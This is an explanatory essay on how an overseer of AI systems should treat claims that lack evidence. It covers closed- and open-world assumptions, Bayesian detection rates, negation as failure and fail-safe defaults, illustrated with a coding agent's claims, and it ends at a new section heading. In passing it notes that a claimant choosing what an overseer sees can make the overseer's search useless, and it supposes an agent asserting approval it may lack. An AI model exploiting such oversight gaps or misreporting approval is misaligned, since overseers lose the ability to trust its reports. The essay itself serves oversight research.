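# Closed-World and Open-World Assumptions in Automated AI Oversight

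## What is an overseer choosing when evidence is missing?

The closed-world and open-world assumptions are two rules from database theory for handling statements that a record does not contain. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if the record neither contains nor implies it, while under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown. These rules matter for AI oversight because AI systems make many statements with no evidence for or against them, and the overseer still has to decide how to treat those statements.

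The closed-world rule works well for flight booking. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If a search finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the natural conclusion is that flight 103 does not fly that route. Nobody enters the routes that planes do not fly, because there are far too many. But as Reiter points out, the convention presumes total knowledge of the subject. A clerk who was unsure about a flight could not leave it out, because that would amount to denying it. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives a similar example with electrical switches. If people report only which switches are up, a system may conclude that every other switch is down, provided they left those switches out because they were down and not because they didn't know.

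*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample entry for the physicist Marie Curie that gives one citizenship, Polish. If the question is whether Curie was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The "no" is correct for Australia, but the entry also leaves out the Russian and French citizenships that Curie held, so the closed-world rule wrongly gives "no" for those countries too. The open-world rule avoids this mistake, but when it is applied to a record that holds only positive facts, it can never give a "no" to any question.

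*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) names two errors. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence justifies only "unknown", as with Curie and France. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when a complete source justifies "no", as a booking agent would do by refusing to rule out flight 103. Which error an overseer risks depends on whether the source is complete for the question asked, and the same source can be complete for one question but not another.

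Logicians state the open-world position more exactly. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) sorts candidate statements by whether they are true in all, none, or only some of the possible states of affairs consistent with the record. Statements true in all of them are entailed, those true in none are contradictory, and the rest are undetermined. For an overseer, an undetermined statement is an unsettled claim that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

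### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

An overseer is the person or AI system that must accept, reject or leave undecided what another AI system says. The claimant is the person or AI system that makes the claim. The job is easy enough when the overseer knows more than the claimant. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods by which a weaker overseer can reliably judge the work of a more capable system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of scalable oversight. An early one, by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, stressed the scarcity of human attention during training, and one by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 stressed systems that can outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer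 more computing resources and having several highly capable systems debate each other, and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* also finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes from research settings.

A weak overseer frequently encounters unsettled claims. It often cannot produce the missing evidence itself and must rely on the available registers, searches and arguments.

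### A coding agent and three claims

Suppose an AI coding agent proposes a change to a company's software. The overseer, who may be an engineer or another AI model, must decide whether the change goes in. The agent says that

- (a) the change has security approval,
- (b) no other service calls the function that the change deletes, and
- (c) the new algorithm is correct on every input.

For (a), the company keeps a register of approvals, and the change is not in it. For (b), the overseer has searched part of the company's code and found no caller. For (c), the agent has supplied an argument that is too long for the overseer to follow, and the overseer has found no mistake in the part it read.

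Claim (a) is the simplest in one respect, because a person with the right authority either approved the change or did not. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that an agent may have no right to make a decision even if it foresees the results more accurately than the engineers do. So no amount of evidence that the change is safe would make (a) true. A well-kept register can show whether somebody approved the change. If the register is complete, the missing entry shows that (a) is false, but if some teams still give approval by email, (a) is unsettled.

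Claim (b) is a negative claim, which reverses the effect of the closed-world rule. The partial search found no caller. If the overseer closes the world over calls, it counts every statement of the form "service X calls this function" as false, and so accepts the agent's claim that no service calls it. The same rule led the overseer to reject the agent's claim about approval. Whether the closed-world rule is strict therefore depends on what the claim asserts.

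The same ambiguity applies to (c). "Correct on every input" means that no failing input exists. An overseer using a closed-world rule could believe the agent because nobody has found a failing input, or refuse to because nobody has proved correctness. The rule therefore has to specify which kinds of fact to treat as false when they are unproven. Reiter's rule does this by negating only positive facts, such as "this flight connects these cities", that nobody can prove from the database.

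### What is true, and what to do meanwhile

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests language models with a case much like claim (a). Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The facts contain nothing about approval. May Service F go into production? The researchers keep the facts, the rule and the question fixed and change only what they tell the model about completeness. If the facts may be incomplete, the right answer is "unknown". If they are complete, the right answer is "false". Another version declares only certain kinds of fact complete, so the answer depends on whether the question concerns one of them. The meaning of the missing approval therefore depends on information about the source that the facts themselves do not supply.

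In another part of the test, the model has to turn its verdict into an action: "approve" for true, "deny" for false, and a request for more information for unknown. This policy is sensible for a deployment desk, but a different overseer could reasonably choose another. An overseer's default verdict is how it treats a claim that stays unsettled. It can accept the claim, reject it, or suspend judgement and ask for more evidence. Suppose the approval register has gaps and (a) is unsettled. If the change corrects a spelling mistake on a help page and anyone can undo it in a minute, the overseer might let it through. If the change touches the login system, the overseer might reject it until someone produces the approval, or it might write to the security team and wait. (a) is unknown in all these cases, but the harm a wrong decision could do differs.

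A change stays out whether the overseer rejects it because it found no evidence of approval or because no approval exists, but the reason it logs affects what later readers conclude. Someone who reads "not approved" may infer that the security team refused or that the agent lied, while someone who reads "no approval found" knows to go and look. Rejecting a change also doesn't mean the claim behind it is unlikely. An overseer can think (b) is very probably true and still block the deletion, because the one caller it missed might be the payroll system. Courts make the same distinction with the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses when a claim stays unproved. A party can lose under this rule without anyone having shown that the claim was false.

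When evidence is missing, an overseer chooses what to infer from the absence and what to do in the meantime. The first choice depends on how complete the source is. The second depends mostly on the stakes and on whether asking for more evidence would help.

### Two senses of "open world"

The vocabulary of the research literature blurs this distinction. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models check scientific claims against evidence. It defines both assumptions as rules for accepting or rejecting a claim, with no option for "unknown". Under these definitions, a closed-world checker rejects a claim unless the evidence supports every part of it, and an open-world checker accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it.

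| | Databases | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world | A fact that is neither recorded nor derivable is false | Reject unless the evidence supports every part of the claim |
| Open world | A fact that is neither recorded nor contradicted is unknown | Accept unless the evidence contradicts the claim |

When the register is incomplete, the open-world assumption from database theory leaves claim (a) unknown, and the overseer must still decide what to do. In Liu and colleagues' version, the overseer accepts the claim because nothing contradicts the agent, and the change may go in even though nobody approved it. A recommendation to "use the open-world assumption" in this sense would badly mislead a cautious reader who had learned the term from database theory.

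The two versions of the closed world can also lead to different verdicts, which is easier to miss. Claim (b) with the partial search is an example. If the overseer closes the world over calls, as a database would, it concludes that no caller exists and accepts the claim. If it uses the definition in Liu and colleagues, it rejects the claim, because a partial search does not establish that there are no callers anywhere. Two researchers could both report that they had applied the closed-world assumption and have reached opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

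Other work on checking claims keeps to the database sense of "open-world". *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its fact-checking model to return "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not mention the claim, and "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes systems that score a claim by looking for a supporting path through a graph of known facts. Under the open-world assumption, a missing path is not evidence that the claim is false, but people routinely interpret the scores as if it were. It seems best to reserve "open-world rule" for the reading that yields "unknown", and to call "accept unless contradicted" a default verdict.

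### Claims the overseer cannot check, and claims nobody can

Claim (c) is unsettled for a different reason from (a) and (b). The agent has offered evidence, possibly conclusive, but the overseer cannot follow it. The claim may still be checkable.

An extreme case came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length at about 60,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page human-readable guide written with the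 help of AI models, but its 22 November draft does not prove the main inequality on which the argument rests.

No reader could have verified this proof by hand, but machines did it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one of the checkers processed the entire proof in just under 28 minutes. The communities also took precautions suited to an untrusted claimant. They ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, where malicious code hidden in the source could do nothing, and two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

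Experts only had to check that the short formal statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. Two separate tools then confirmed that the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* recommends a similar division of labour for code. A reviewer who cannot judge every change can still judge the decisions and contracts that machines check the changes against, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

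The coding agent could do the same for (c) by supplying a machine-checkable proof. The overseer would then only have to read the formal statement of what "correct" means for this algorithm and check that it covers what the company cares about. For claim (b), searching all the code instead of part of it may be enough.

Some claims can never be checked, however strong the overseer is. Suppose the agent added that nobody had ever relied on the deleted function in the years before the company kept logs, and suppose no other trace of those years survives. Suspending judgement makes sense as a default verdict only while there is something to wait for. For (c) the overseer can wait for a machine-checked proof, and for (b) it can wait for the full search. No evidence will ever arrive for the claim about the lost years, so if the change has to stay out until the claim is settled, an overseer that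 suspends judgement has in effect rejected the change.

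## When does failing to find evidence make a claim less likely?

In the coding example, claim (a) was that the change has security approval. The approval register has gaps because some teams approve changes by email. Suppose the overseer searches the company's email archive and finds no approval there either. Approval now looks less likely, but how much less depends on how good the search was.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. It needs three numbers:

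- the prior p, which is the probability the overseer gave the claim before searching
- the detection rate d, which is the probability that the search would have found evidence for the claim if the claim were true
- the false-support rate f, which is the probability that the search would have found apparent support even if the claim were false, such as an email saying "approved" about some other change.

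A search can come back empty because the claim is true and the search missed the evidence, which has probability p(1 − d). It can also come back empty because the claim is false and nothing misleading turned up, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The claim's new probability is the share of empty searches in which it is true:

P(claim, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

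Suppose p is 0.5 and f is 0, so 100 of 200 changes like this one have approval. If d is 0.25, the search finds 25 of the approvals. It finds nothing for the other 75 approved changes and all 100 unapproved ones, so the probability of approval after an empty search is 75/175, or 0.43. If d is 0.95, the search misses only 5 approvals, and the probability falls to 5/105, or 0.05. The result also depends on the prior, so an overseer who was 90% sure of the approval beforehand would still give it a probability of 0.31 after an empty search with d at 0.95.

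Under the formula, an empty search multiplies the odds on the claim by (1 − d)/(1 − f). This makes the claim less likely if d is greater than f, leaves it unchanged if they are equal, and makes it more likely if f is greater. The last case could happen if agents with a real approval seldom mention it in emails, while agents without one often send reassurances that they have it. With d at 0.3 and f at 0.5, finding no such emails would raise the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.58.

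Claim (b) is that no other service calls the deleted function. The search looks for a caller, so the three numbers apply to the statement that a caller exists. If a search with a detection rate of 0.95 finds nothing, the probability of a caller falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the probability of (b) rises to 0.95.

### Searching twice

Suppose the probability that an approval exists is 0.5, and a search of the archive would find a real approval half the time. One empty search lowers the probability to 0.33. If a second search is independent, it would find half of the real approvals the first one missed, so both would miss a quarter of them. If both come back empty, the probability falls to 0.20. But if the second search runs the same query on the same emails, it misses everything the first one missed, and the probability stays at 0.33.

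This difference grows with the number of searches. Ten independent searches that find nothing would leave a probability of about 0.001 that the approval exists. But if half of all approvals happen in phone calls that leave no emails, no number of email searches can lower that probability below 0.33. An overseer that asks ten copies of one AI model to look for an approval may face a similar limit, since the copies probably miss the same evidence.

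### Is the argument from ignorance a fallacy?

Reasoning from missing evidence can be sensible, as when people argue that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Logic textbooks, however, have long treated such reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, trace the fallacy to John Locke and give a typical bad example, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

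*Arguments from Ignorance*, by the philosopher Douglas Walton, discusses both reasonable everyday uses of the argument and abuses such as the Salem witchcraft trials. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out Walton's version of the sound argument: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it; I have none; so the claim is false. The first premise amounts to setting d at 1, so the formula gives the claim a probability of 0. The closed-world rule rests on the same premise, which Stephens notes is only probable in most real cases.

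Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, holds that an argument from ignorance is sound only if the source is complete and the reasoner has searched it extensively. A Belfast–Dublin timetable that lists stops at Dundalk and Drogheda meets both conditions, so a reader can conclude that the train doesn't stop at Newry. Both conditions contribute to d in the formula. If the email archive holds 90% of approvals and the search finds 90% of those it holds, d is 0.81, and an empty search lowers the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.16.

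Many people remain suspicious of such arguments. Cummings asked 879 members of the British public about several kinds of reasoning, and one man said that 40 years of using a food additive without known harm suggested it was safe but didn't prove it. Cummings thinks such responses set the standard for knowledge too high. But the man seems right, because an empty search is evidence and not proof whenever d is below 1. Cummings also cites the philosopher Robinson, who held in 1971 that ignorance justifies suspending judgement but never taking a side. That is good advice for someone who hasn't searched, but someone who has the timetable can justifiably take a side.

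Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and colleagues attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to our tests' poor ability to detect ghosts and our low prior belief in them. They also show that, at a prior of 0.5, a positive result tells us more than a negative one when the test misses a good deal but seldom raises a false alarm. For example, if the test's detection rate (d) is 0.5 and its false alarm rate (f) is 0.05, a positive result makes the claim 91% likely to be true, while a negative result makes it only 66% likely to be false.

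Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 73 people read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Positive arguments averaged only slightly higher than negative ones, at 4.53 and 4.27. The negative dialogues seem a poor test of missing evidence, because a source that says privatisation is not beneficial has offered evidence.

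The second experiment, with 72 students, tested inferences from silence more directly. Students rated how strongly a source's silence supports a conclusion. In the library example, they gave 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing, but only 4.0 to the inference that it is missing because the catalogue doesn't list it as on the shelf. Arguments of the first kind, which have the same form as the ghost argument, averaged 3.36 across all four topics. The researchers stress that this differs significantly from zero, but that result was easy to get because ratings couldn't go below zero. The variation between topics is better evidence that people judge these arguments by more than their form. Neither experiment asked people to estimate d or f, so the results can't show whether people adjust their beliefs by the right amount.

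Hahn and colleagues also use a staff picnic to show that sources vary in how complete they are. The organiser says Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is almost no evidence that he is coming, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies, because each one makes it more likely that Smith would have written by now if he were staying away.

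### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used this slogan in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens tests it with the same probability rule and finds it false whenever somebody has searched for evidence that was more likely to turn up if the claim were true. Tracks in the snow are more likely if a bear has visited, so someone who looks for tracks and finds none has some evidence that no bear came.

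The slogan is right in some cases. If nobody looks for tracks, nobody will see any whether or not a bear came, so d and f are both close to 0. A search is equally useless if a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. A claimant that chooses what to show an overseer can make the overseer's search useless in the same way. The slogan is also right as a point of logic, because an empty search never disproves a claim unless d is 1.

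Treating a failed search as no evidence can also be almost right. Stephens mentions that the philosopher Elliott Sober analysed missing evidence in debates about fossils, where detection rates can be tiny. The forum post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* points out that fossils form so rarely that a gap in the record is very weak evidence. If an intermediate species that existed had a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that somebody has found, the gap would lower the probability that it existed from 0.5 to 0.4975. Calling that "no evidence" would be off by only a quarter of a percentage point, but it would be a serious mistake to say the same of a search with a detection rate of 0.95.

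### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often rely on news reaching them instead of searching for evidence. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had barely covered it. The same reasoning works well for a claim that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, because news of that would reach everybody.

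*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists Goldberg's five conditions for such a belief to be reliable enough for knowledge. A source must exist that reports on such matters, it must reliably uncover and publish them, and enough time must have passed for it to do so. The person must have heard nothing, and must be someone a report would have reached. Hearing nothing is the empty search, and the other four conditions determine d. Suppose a newspaper has a 0.9 chance of uncovering a story and a 0.8 chance of having printed it by now if it did, and a reader has a 0.7 chance of seeing it in print. Each chance is high, but multiplied together they give a detection rate of only about 0.5.

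The same paper compares two people who each dismiss a claim because they think the newspapers would have reported it if it were true. Victoria, in Manhattan, hears that Canada has declared war on the United States. Jim, a white worker in 1980s Detroit, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers without cause. Victoria is right because the newspapers would have covered a war, but Jim is wrong because they did not reliably report racial injustice. Jim overestimated d, and the lack of coverage could not have shown him his mistake.

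### The weight of evidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An overseer may give a claim a probability of 0.5 because it knows nothing about the claim, or because it has plenty of evidence, split evenly for and against. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

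New evidence changes an overseer's probability less when the overseer already has a long record to go on. Suppose one coding agent is new, and another has made 1,000 claims, of which 500 proved true. With no other information, the overseer might give the next claim from either agent a probability of 0.5. Each agent then makes a claim that proves false. If the overseer started by treating every accuracy rate as equally likely, its probability for the next claim drops to 0.33 for the new agent but only to 0.4995 for the experienced one.

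For an unsettled claim, weight helps the overseer decide whether to keep searching. One more check could change its estimate for the new agent a lot, but its estimate for the old one very little. If the overseer logs only "0.5", the next reader can't tell how much evidence is behind that number, so the overseer should also record what it searched.

### Estimating the detection rate

This reasoning requires knowing d, which the overseer can measure for some claims. It could hide twenty known callers in a copy of the company's code and count how many its search finds, much as auditors of AI models can plant known faults. The test is less reliable the more the planted callers differ from the real ones.

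Claim (c), that the new algorithm is correct on every input, is much harder to assess. The overseer found no mistake in the part of the agent's argument that it read, but this is strong evidence only if it would probably have noticed one. Suppose the overseer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the argument is flawed, and never mistakes a sound step for a faulty one. Finding no mistake would lower the probability of a flaw to 0.05 if the overseer's detection rate were 0.95, but only to 0.49 if the rate were 0.05. The overseer could hardly run the planting test here to estimate its detection rate, because it would have to invent the kind of subtle mistake that a more capable agent makes.

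Reading the argument again doesn't help much either. If the overseer thinks its detection rate is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05, one reading that finds nothing leaves the probability of a flaw at 0.33. A second lowers it only to 0.31, even if the two readings are independent once the detection rate is fixed. If the detection rate were known to be 0.5, the second reading would lower the probability to 0.20. The drop is smaller when the rate is uncertain because, if there is a flaw, the first failure to find it suggests that the overseer is bad at finding such flaws.

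The overseer might instead rely on others to find the flaw. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies Goldberg's reasoning to lay people who can't assess the objections they hear to scientific claims. They can reasonably think that if an objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi holds that experts must publicly answer even bad objections to earn the public's trust. Levy replies that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from an evasive one either. An overseer that questions the coding agent about each doubtful step has the same difficulty.

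But Levy admits that trust in experts can feel the same whether the objections to science it leads people to dismiss are bad or good. It also works only for the broad outlines of matters that get wide attention, since a lay person would probably never hear about a small revision to a climate estimate. The coding agent's argument has had no such attention, and if the agent wrote it this morning, nobody else has had time to look for the mistake.

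## How do databases turn missing records into negative answers?

A booking system answers "no" whenever its search finds no flight, without estimating how likely the search was to miss one. Reiter's closed-world rule defines exactly which negative answers this produces and shows when they can be wrong.

### Reiter's rule

The rule applies to ground atomic facts. An atomic fact applies one predicate, which is a property or relation such as "has approval" or "calls", without any "and", "or" or "not". It is ground if it names the things it is about. "Change 102 has approval" is ground, and "some change has approval" is not. For every ground atomic fact that nobody can derive from the database, Reiter adds its negation. If DB is the database, P a predicate and c one or more named things, the rule adds the set

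{ ¬P(c) : DB does not prove P(c) }

and the closed-world answers are whatever follows from DB and this set together. Suppose the approval register covers changes 101 to 104 and lists approvals for 101 and 103. The rule adds that 102 has no approval and that 104 has none.

A fact can be derivable without having its own entry. In Reiter's inventory example, the supplier table has no line for Foobar, but the database also contains a general statement that Foobar supplies every widget. Someone who read each missing line as a "no" would wrongly conclude that Foobar doesn't supply widgets. Under Reiter's rule, the answer is "no" only for the three parts that aren't widgets. Similarly, if company policy gives standing approval to all documentation-only changes, an overseer that only looks for an entry will wrongly report that such a change has no approval.

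Under the closed-world assumption, people don't have to enter negative facts. Reiter describes a table of four teachers and three students, which lists four of the twelve possible pairs. Under the open-world assumption, the database can't name any teacher who does not teach student B unless somebody also enters the eight negative facts. In a company where any of 20 people can approve any of 10,000 changes, and each change gets one approval, there would be 190,000 negative facts. Reiter showed that a computer never has to list them. To find unapproved changes, it removes the approved changes from the list of all changes.

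This works only if both lists are complete. If an agent edits a file on the server without registering the change, the edit won't show up among the unapproved changes, because it isn't on the list of changes. The rule therefore suits timetables, payrolls and registers, where somebody can list the items and is responsible for entering each new fact, but not the ways an algorithm could fail, which nobody can list in advance.

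### "Service A or service B has approval"

Suppose the minutes of a security meeting record that the team approved service A or service B, because the note-taker couldn't remember which. The company enters this in its database. Neither approval follows from the database, so the rule adds that A wasn't approved and that B wasn't approved. Together, these additions contradict the minutes. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the database can now be used to prove anything.

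An overseer could easily miss this. If someone asks about A on Monday and about B on Tuesday, it answers "no" both times. Each answer alone is compatible with the minutes, but they can't both be right.

Reiter proved that the rule never creates a contradiction in a consistent Horn database. Such a database may contain plain facts, rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and prohibitions of the form "these facts cannot all hold". It may not contain statements that offer a choice of positive facts, as the minutes do. In a consistent Horn database, the facts that follow from it can all be true while every other fact is false, so the rule can safely deny the others. The rule can also be consistent when a database isn't Horn. If the register also had a plain entry for A, for example, the rule would deny approval only to B, which is compatible with the minutes.

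Consistent answers can still be false, for example if the approval for change 102 is in somebody's email.

In 1982 the computer scientist Jack Minker proposed a generalised closed-world assumption that handles such choices. It considers the minimal states of affairs, those that fit the database but would stop fitting it if any of their positive facts were removed. An atomic fact counts as false only if it is false in every minimal state. The minutes allow two minimal states, one where only A is approved and one where only B is. Service C, which appears nowhere in the records, is approved in neither, so the answer for C is "no". A and B rightly stay unsettled. A consistent Horn database has only one minimal state, and there Minker's rule agrees with Reiter's.

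Minker's rule also leaves open whether the team approved both services. Under a later extension, the answer is no, because neither minimal state includes both approvals. That may go too far, since the note-taker might not have meant to exclude that possibility. There can also be many minimal states. Twenty unrelated notes like this one would allow 2²⁰, or about a million.

### When a failed search counts as a "no"

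Reiter's rule requires that no proof of a fact exists, but a computer can't always determine this. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) explains that no procedure can decide in general whether a program's rules prove a given fact. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) instead uses a condition that a computer can observe. If a program tries every possible proof of a fact and they all fail, it infers that the fact is false. The logic programming language Prolog treats negation this way.

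Suppose a deployment program has two rules:

- A change may ship if it passed its tests and has no block.
- A change has a block if a reviewer objected and did not withdraw the objection.

The record shows that change 102 passed its tests and that a reviewer objected. To prove that 102 may ship, the program finds the test result and then has to show that there is no block, which it does by trying to prove that there is one. It finds the objection but no record of a withdrawal, so it infers that the reviewer did not withdraw the objection. This proves that there is a block, so 102 may not ship.

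A gap in this record could cause either kind of mistake. If the reviewer withdrew the objection but nobody recorded the withdrawal, the program holds back a change that should ship. If nobody recorded the objection itself, the program ships a change that should be held back. A missing test result would hold the change back. The effect depends on how many negations separate the missing fact from the conclusion. The gap stops the change if there are zero or two negations and lets it through if there is one.

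A search for a proof can go on forever. Suppose service A is trustworthy if service B is, and B is trustworthy if A is. A program trying to prove that A is trustworthy has to check B, which sends it back to A, and so on. Under Reiter's rule, neither is trustworthy because no proof exists, but Clark's method gives no answer. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* defends giving no answer. Clark assumes that the rules for a fact cover every way it could be true, so "if" becomes "if and only if". Here, this means only that A is trustworthy if and only if B is, which is true whether both are trustworthy or neither is.

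A search that runs out of time hasn't failed in Clark's sense either. If an overseer stops looking for callers of a function after ten minutes, it should log "search unfinished", because "no caller found" would suggest that the search was complete.

Clark's method can also give a wrong answer when a question doesn't name its subject. Suppose the register lists an approval for change 101 and none for 102. If asked whether any change lacks approval, a Prolog program may look for a change that has approval, find 101, and answer "no", even though it answers "yes" when asked whether 102 lacks approval. Apt and Bol show this fault with a small program about positive numbers and expect most Prolog systems to have it. Clark's remedy was to apply the method only to ground facts, which contain no variables. An overseer should therefore ask about each change by name.

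### How a new record overturns an old answer

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and closed-world reasoning lacks it. "Change 102 has no approval" follows from the register only until someone enters an approval for that change. A new record can also overturn a positive conclusion, such as that a change may ship because the program found no objection to it.

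New facts can also restore a conclusion that a program has dropped. In an example from *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a program is told that a resort is on a beach and infers that guests can swim there. It drops this conclusion when told that the resort is on an enclosed bay near a big city, where people usually can't swim. When told that the resort is in British Columbia, which is an exception, it again infers that guests can swim.

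Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of such reasoning. In the first, the information is complete, as in a timetable, and the closed-world rule only saves the publisher from listing every connection that doesn't exist. In the second, people draw conclusions from incomplete information. Told that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that Tweety can fly, but they retract this when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

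The difference matters when an overseer reviews its past decisions. If the register is complete and always up to date, a new approval for 102 was just made, and yesterday's "no" was correct. If the register has gaps, the approval may be a month old, in which case yesterday's "no" was wrong. So the overseer should record when it searched and which missing facts each decision relied on, so that it knows which decisions to reopen when a new record arrives. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. An overseer can quickly withdraw its conclusion that no service calls a function, but acting on that conclusion may already have crashed the payroll system.

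### Two kinds of "not"

In 1991 the logicians Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed that programs use two kinds of negation. Negation as failure holds when the program can't prove a fact. The other kind, often called strong negation, holds only when the program can prove that the fact is false. The choice matters in an example they credited to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, in which a school bus may cross a railway if no train is coming. A programmer could write this rule as "cross if you can't prove that a train is coming" or "cross if you can prove that no train is coming".

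| What the record contains | Cross if you can't prove a train is coming | Cross if you can prove no train is coming |
|---|---|---|
| A train is coming | Wait | Wait |
| No train is coming | Cross | Cross |
| Nothing about trains | Cross | Wait |

The two versions differ only when the record doesn't show whether a train is coming. In that case, the version with negation as failure could kill the children on the bus. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* describes negation as failure as expressing the absence of belief, and a driver may not believe that a train is coming because they haven't looked.

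With both negations available, a programmer can write the closed-world assumption as a rule for one predicate. For example, if the program can't prove that a train is coming, it concludes that none is. This rule is reasonable if working sensors cover every approach to the crossing. The programmer can include it for trains and leave it out for people on the track, whom the sensors don't detect. Reiter's rule, by contrast, applies the assumption to every predicate in the database.

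The coding agent's overseer faces the same choice with claim (b). It can permit the deletion whenever it fails to find a caller, or only when it has established that no caller exists.

### Which predicate should the overseer close?

The default can differ between items in a record. In the switches example from *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the system concludes that a switch is off unless someone reports it up, and that a circuit breaker works unless someone reports it broken.

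Suppose an overseer finds neither an approval nor a block on record for a proposed change. If it assumes its list of approvals is complete, it concludes that the change is not approved, and a company that ships only approved changes would not ship it. If it instead assumes its list of blocks is complete, it concludes that the change is not blocked, and a company that ships everything except blocked changes would ship it.

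The overseer may not be able to close both predicates. If company policy is that every change is either approved or blocked, closing both would make a change with no record neither approved nor blocked, the same contradiction as in the meeting minutes. The overseer then has to choose one, so an instruction to "assume a closed world" is incomplete unless it specifies which predicate to close.

Evidence can sometimes settle the choice. If the company records every approval but only some blocks, the overseer can infer "not approved" when no approval is recorded, but it can't infer "not blocked" when no block is recorded. The overseer could learn that the approval records are complete from a completeness statement, which asserts that a source contains every true fact of a given kind. If both records have gaps, neither inference is safe, and the overseer needs a default verdict.

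In computer security, the standard default for this situation is to refuse access unless the system finds a reason to permit it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed this rule, which they called "fail-safe defaults", among eight principles for protecting information in 1975. They argued that designers of a large system will always overlook some cases, and that refusal is safer for those. They also argued that wrong refusals are easier to notice, since a user who can't open a file will complain, while one who can open a file they shouldn't see may keep quiet.

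Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 changes and block the other 100, and the approval and block records are each missing 5% of their entries. An overseer that admits only changes with a recorded approval holds back 45 good changes, and the engineers who wrote them soon ask why. If it instead admits every change without a recorded block, it lets in 5 bad changes, and nobody may notice until something breaks. A fail-safe default delays the 45 good changes to keep out the 5 bad ones. This is probably the right choice for the login system, but it may not be worth the trouble for spelling mistakes on a help page.

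Refusal isn't always the safe choice, either. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can use in an emergency but outsiders can't use to enter. If the door stayed locked until somebody proved there was a fire, people could die inside. An overseer faces a similar case if the proposed change would stop an ongoing leak of customer data. Wrongly concluding "not approved" would let the leak continue, while wrongly concluding "not blocked" might let in a faulty repair that engineers could undo tomorrow. It is safer to apply the closed-world assumption to the predicate for which a wrong "no" does less harm, which in this case is "blocked".

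An organisation can also remove the uncertainty about permissions by making the record itself create the permission. On many computer systems, for example, a user has permission to open a file only if the file's access list includes that user, so a missing name means no permission. The company could similarly decide that an approval takes effect only when someone enters it in the register. An email saying "approved" would then be a promise to approve, and a missing entry would mean that claim (a) is false. This would not work for claim (b), because a service can call the function without anyone recording the call.

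## How can a source be complete for one question and not for another?

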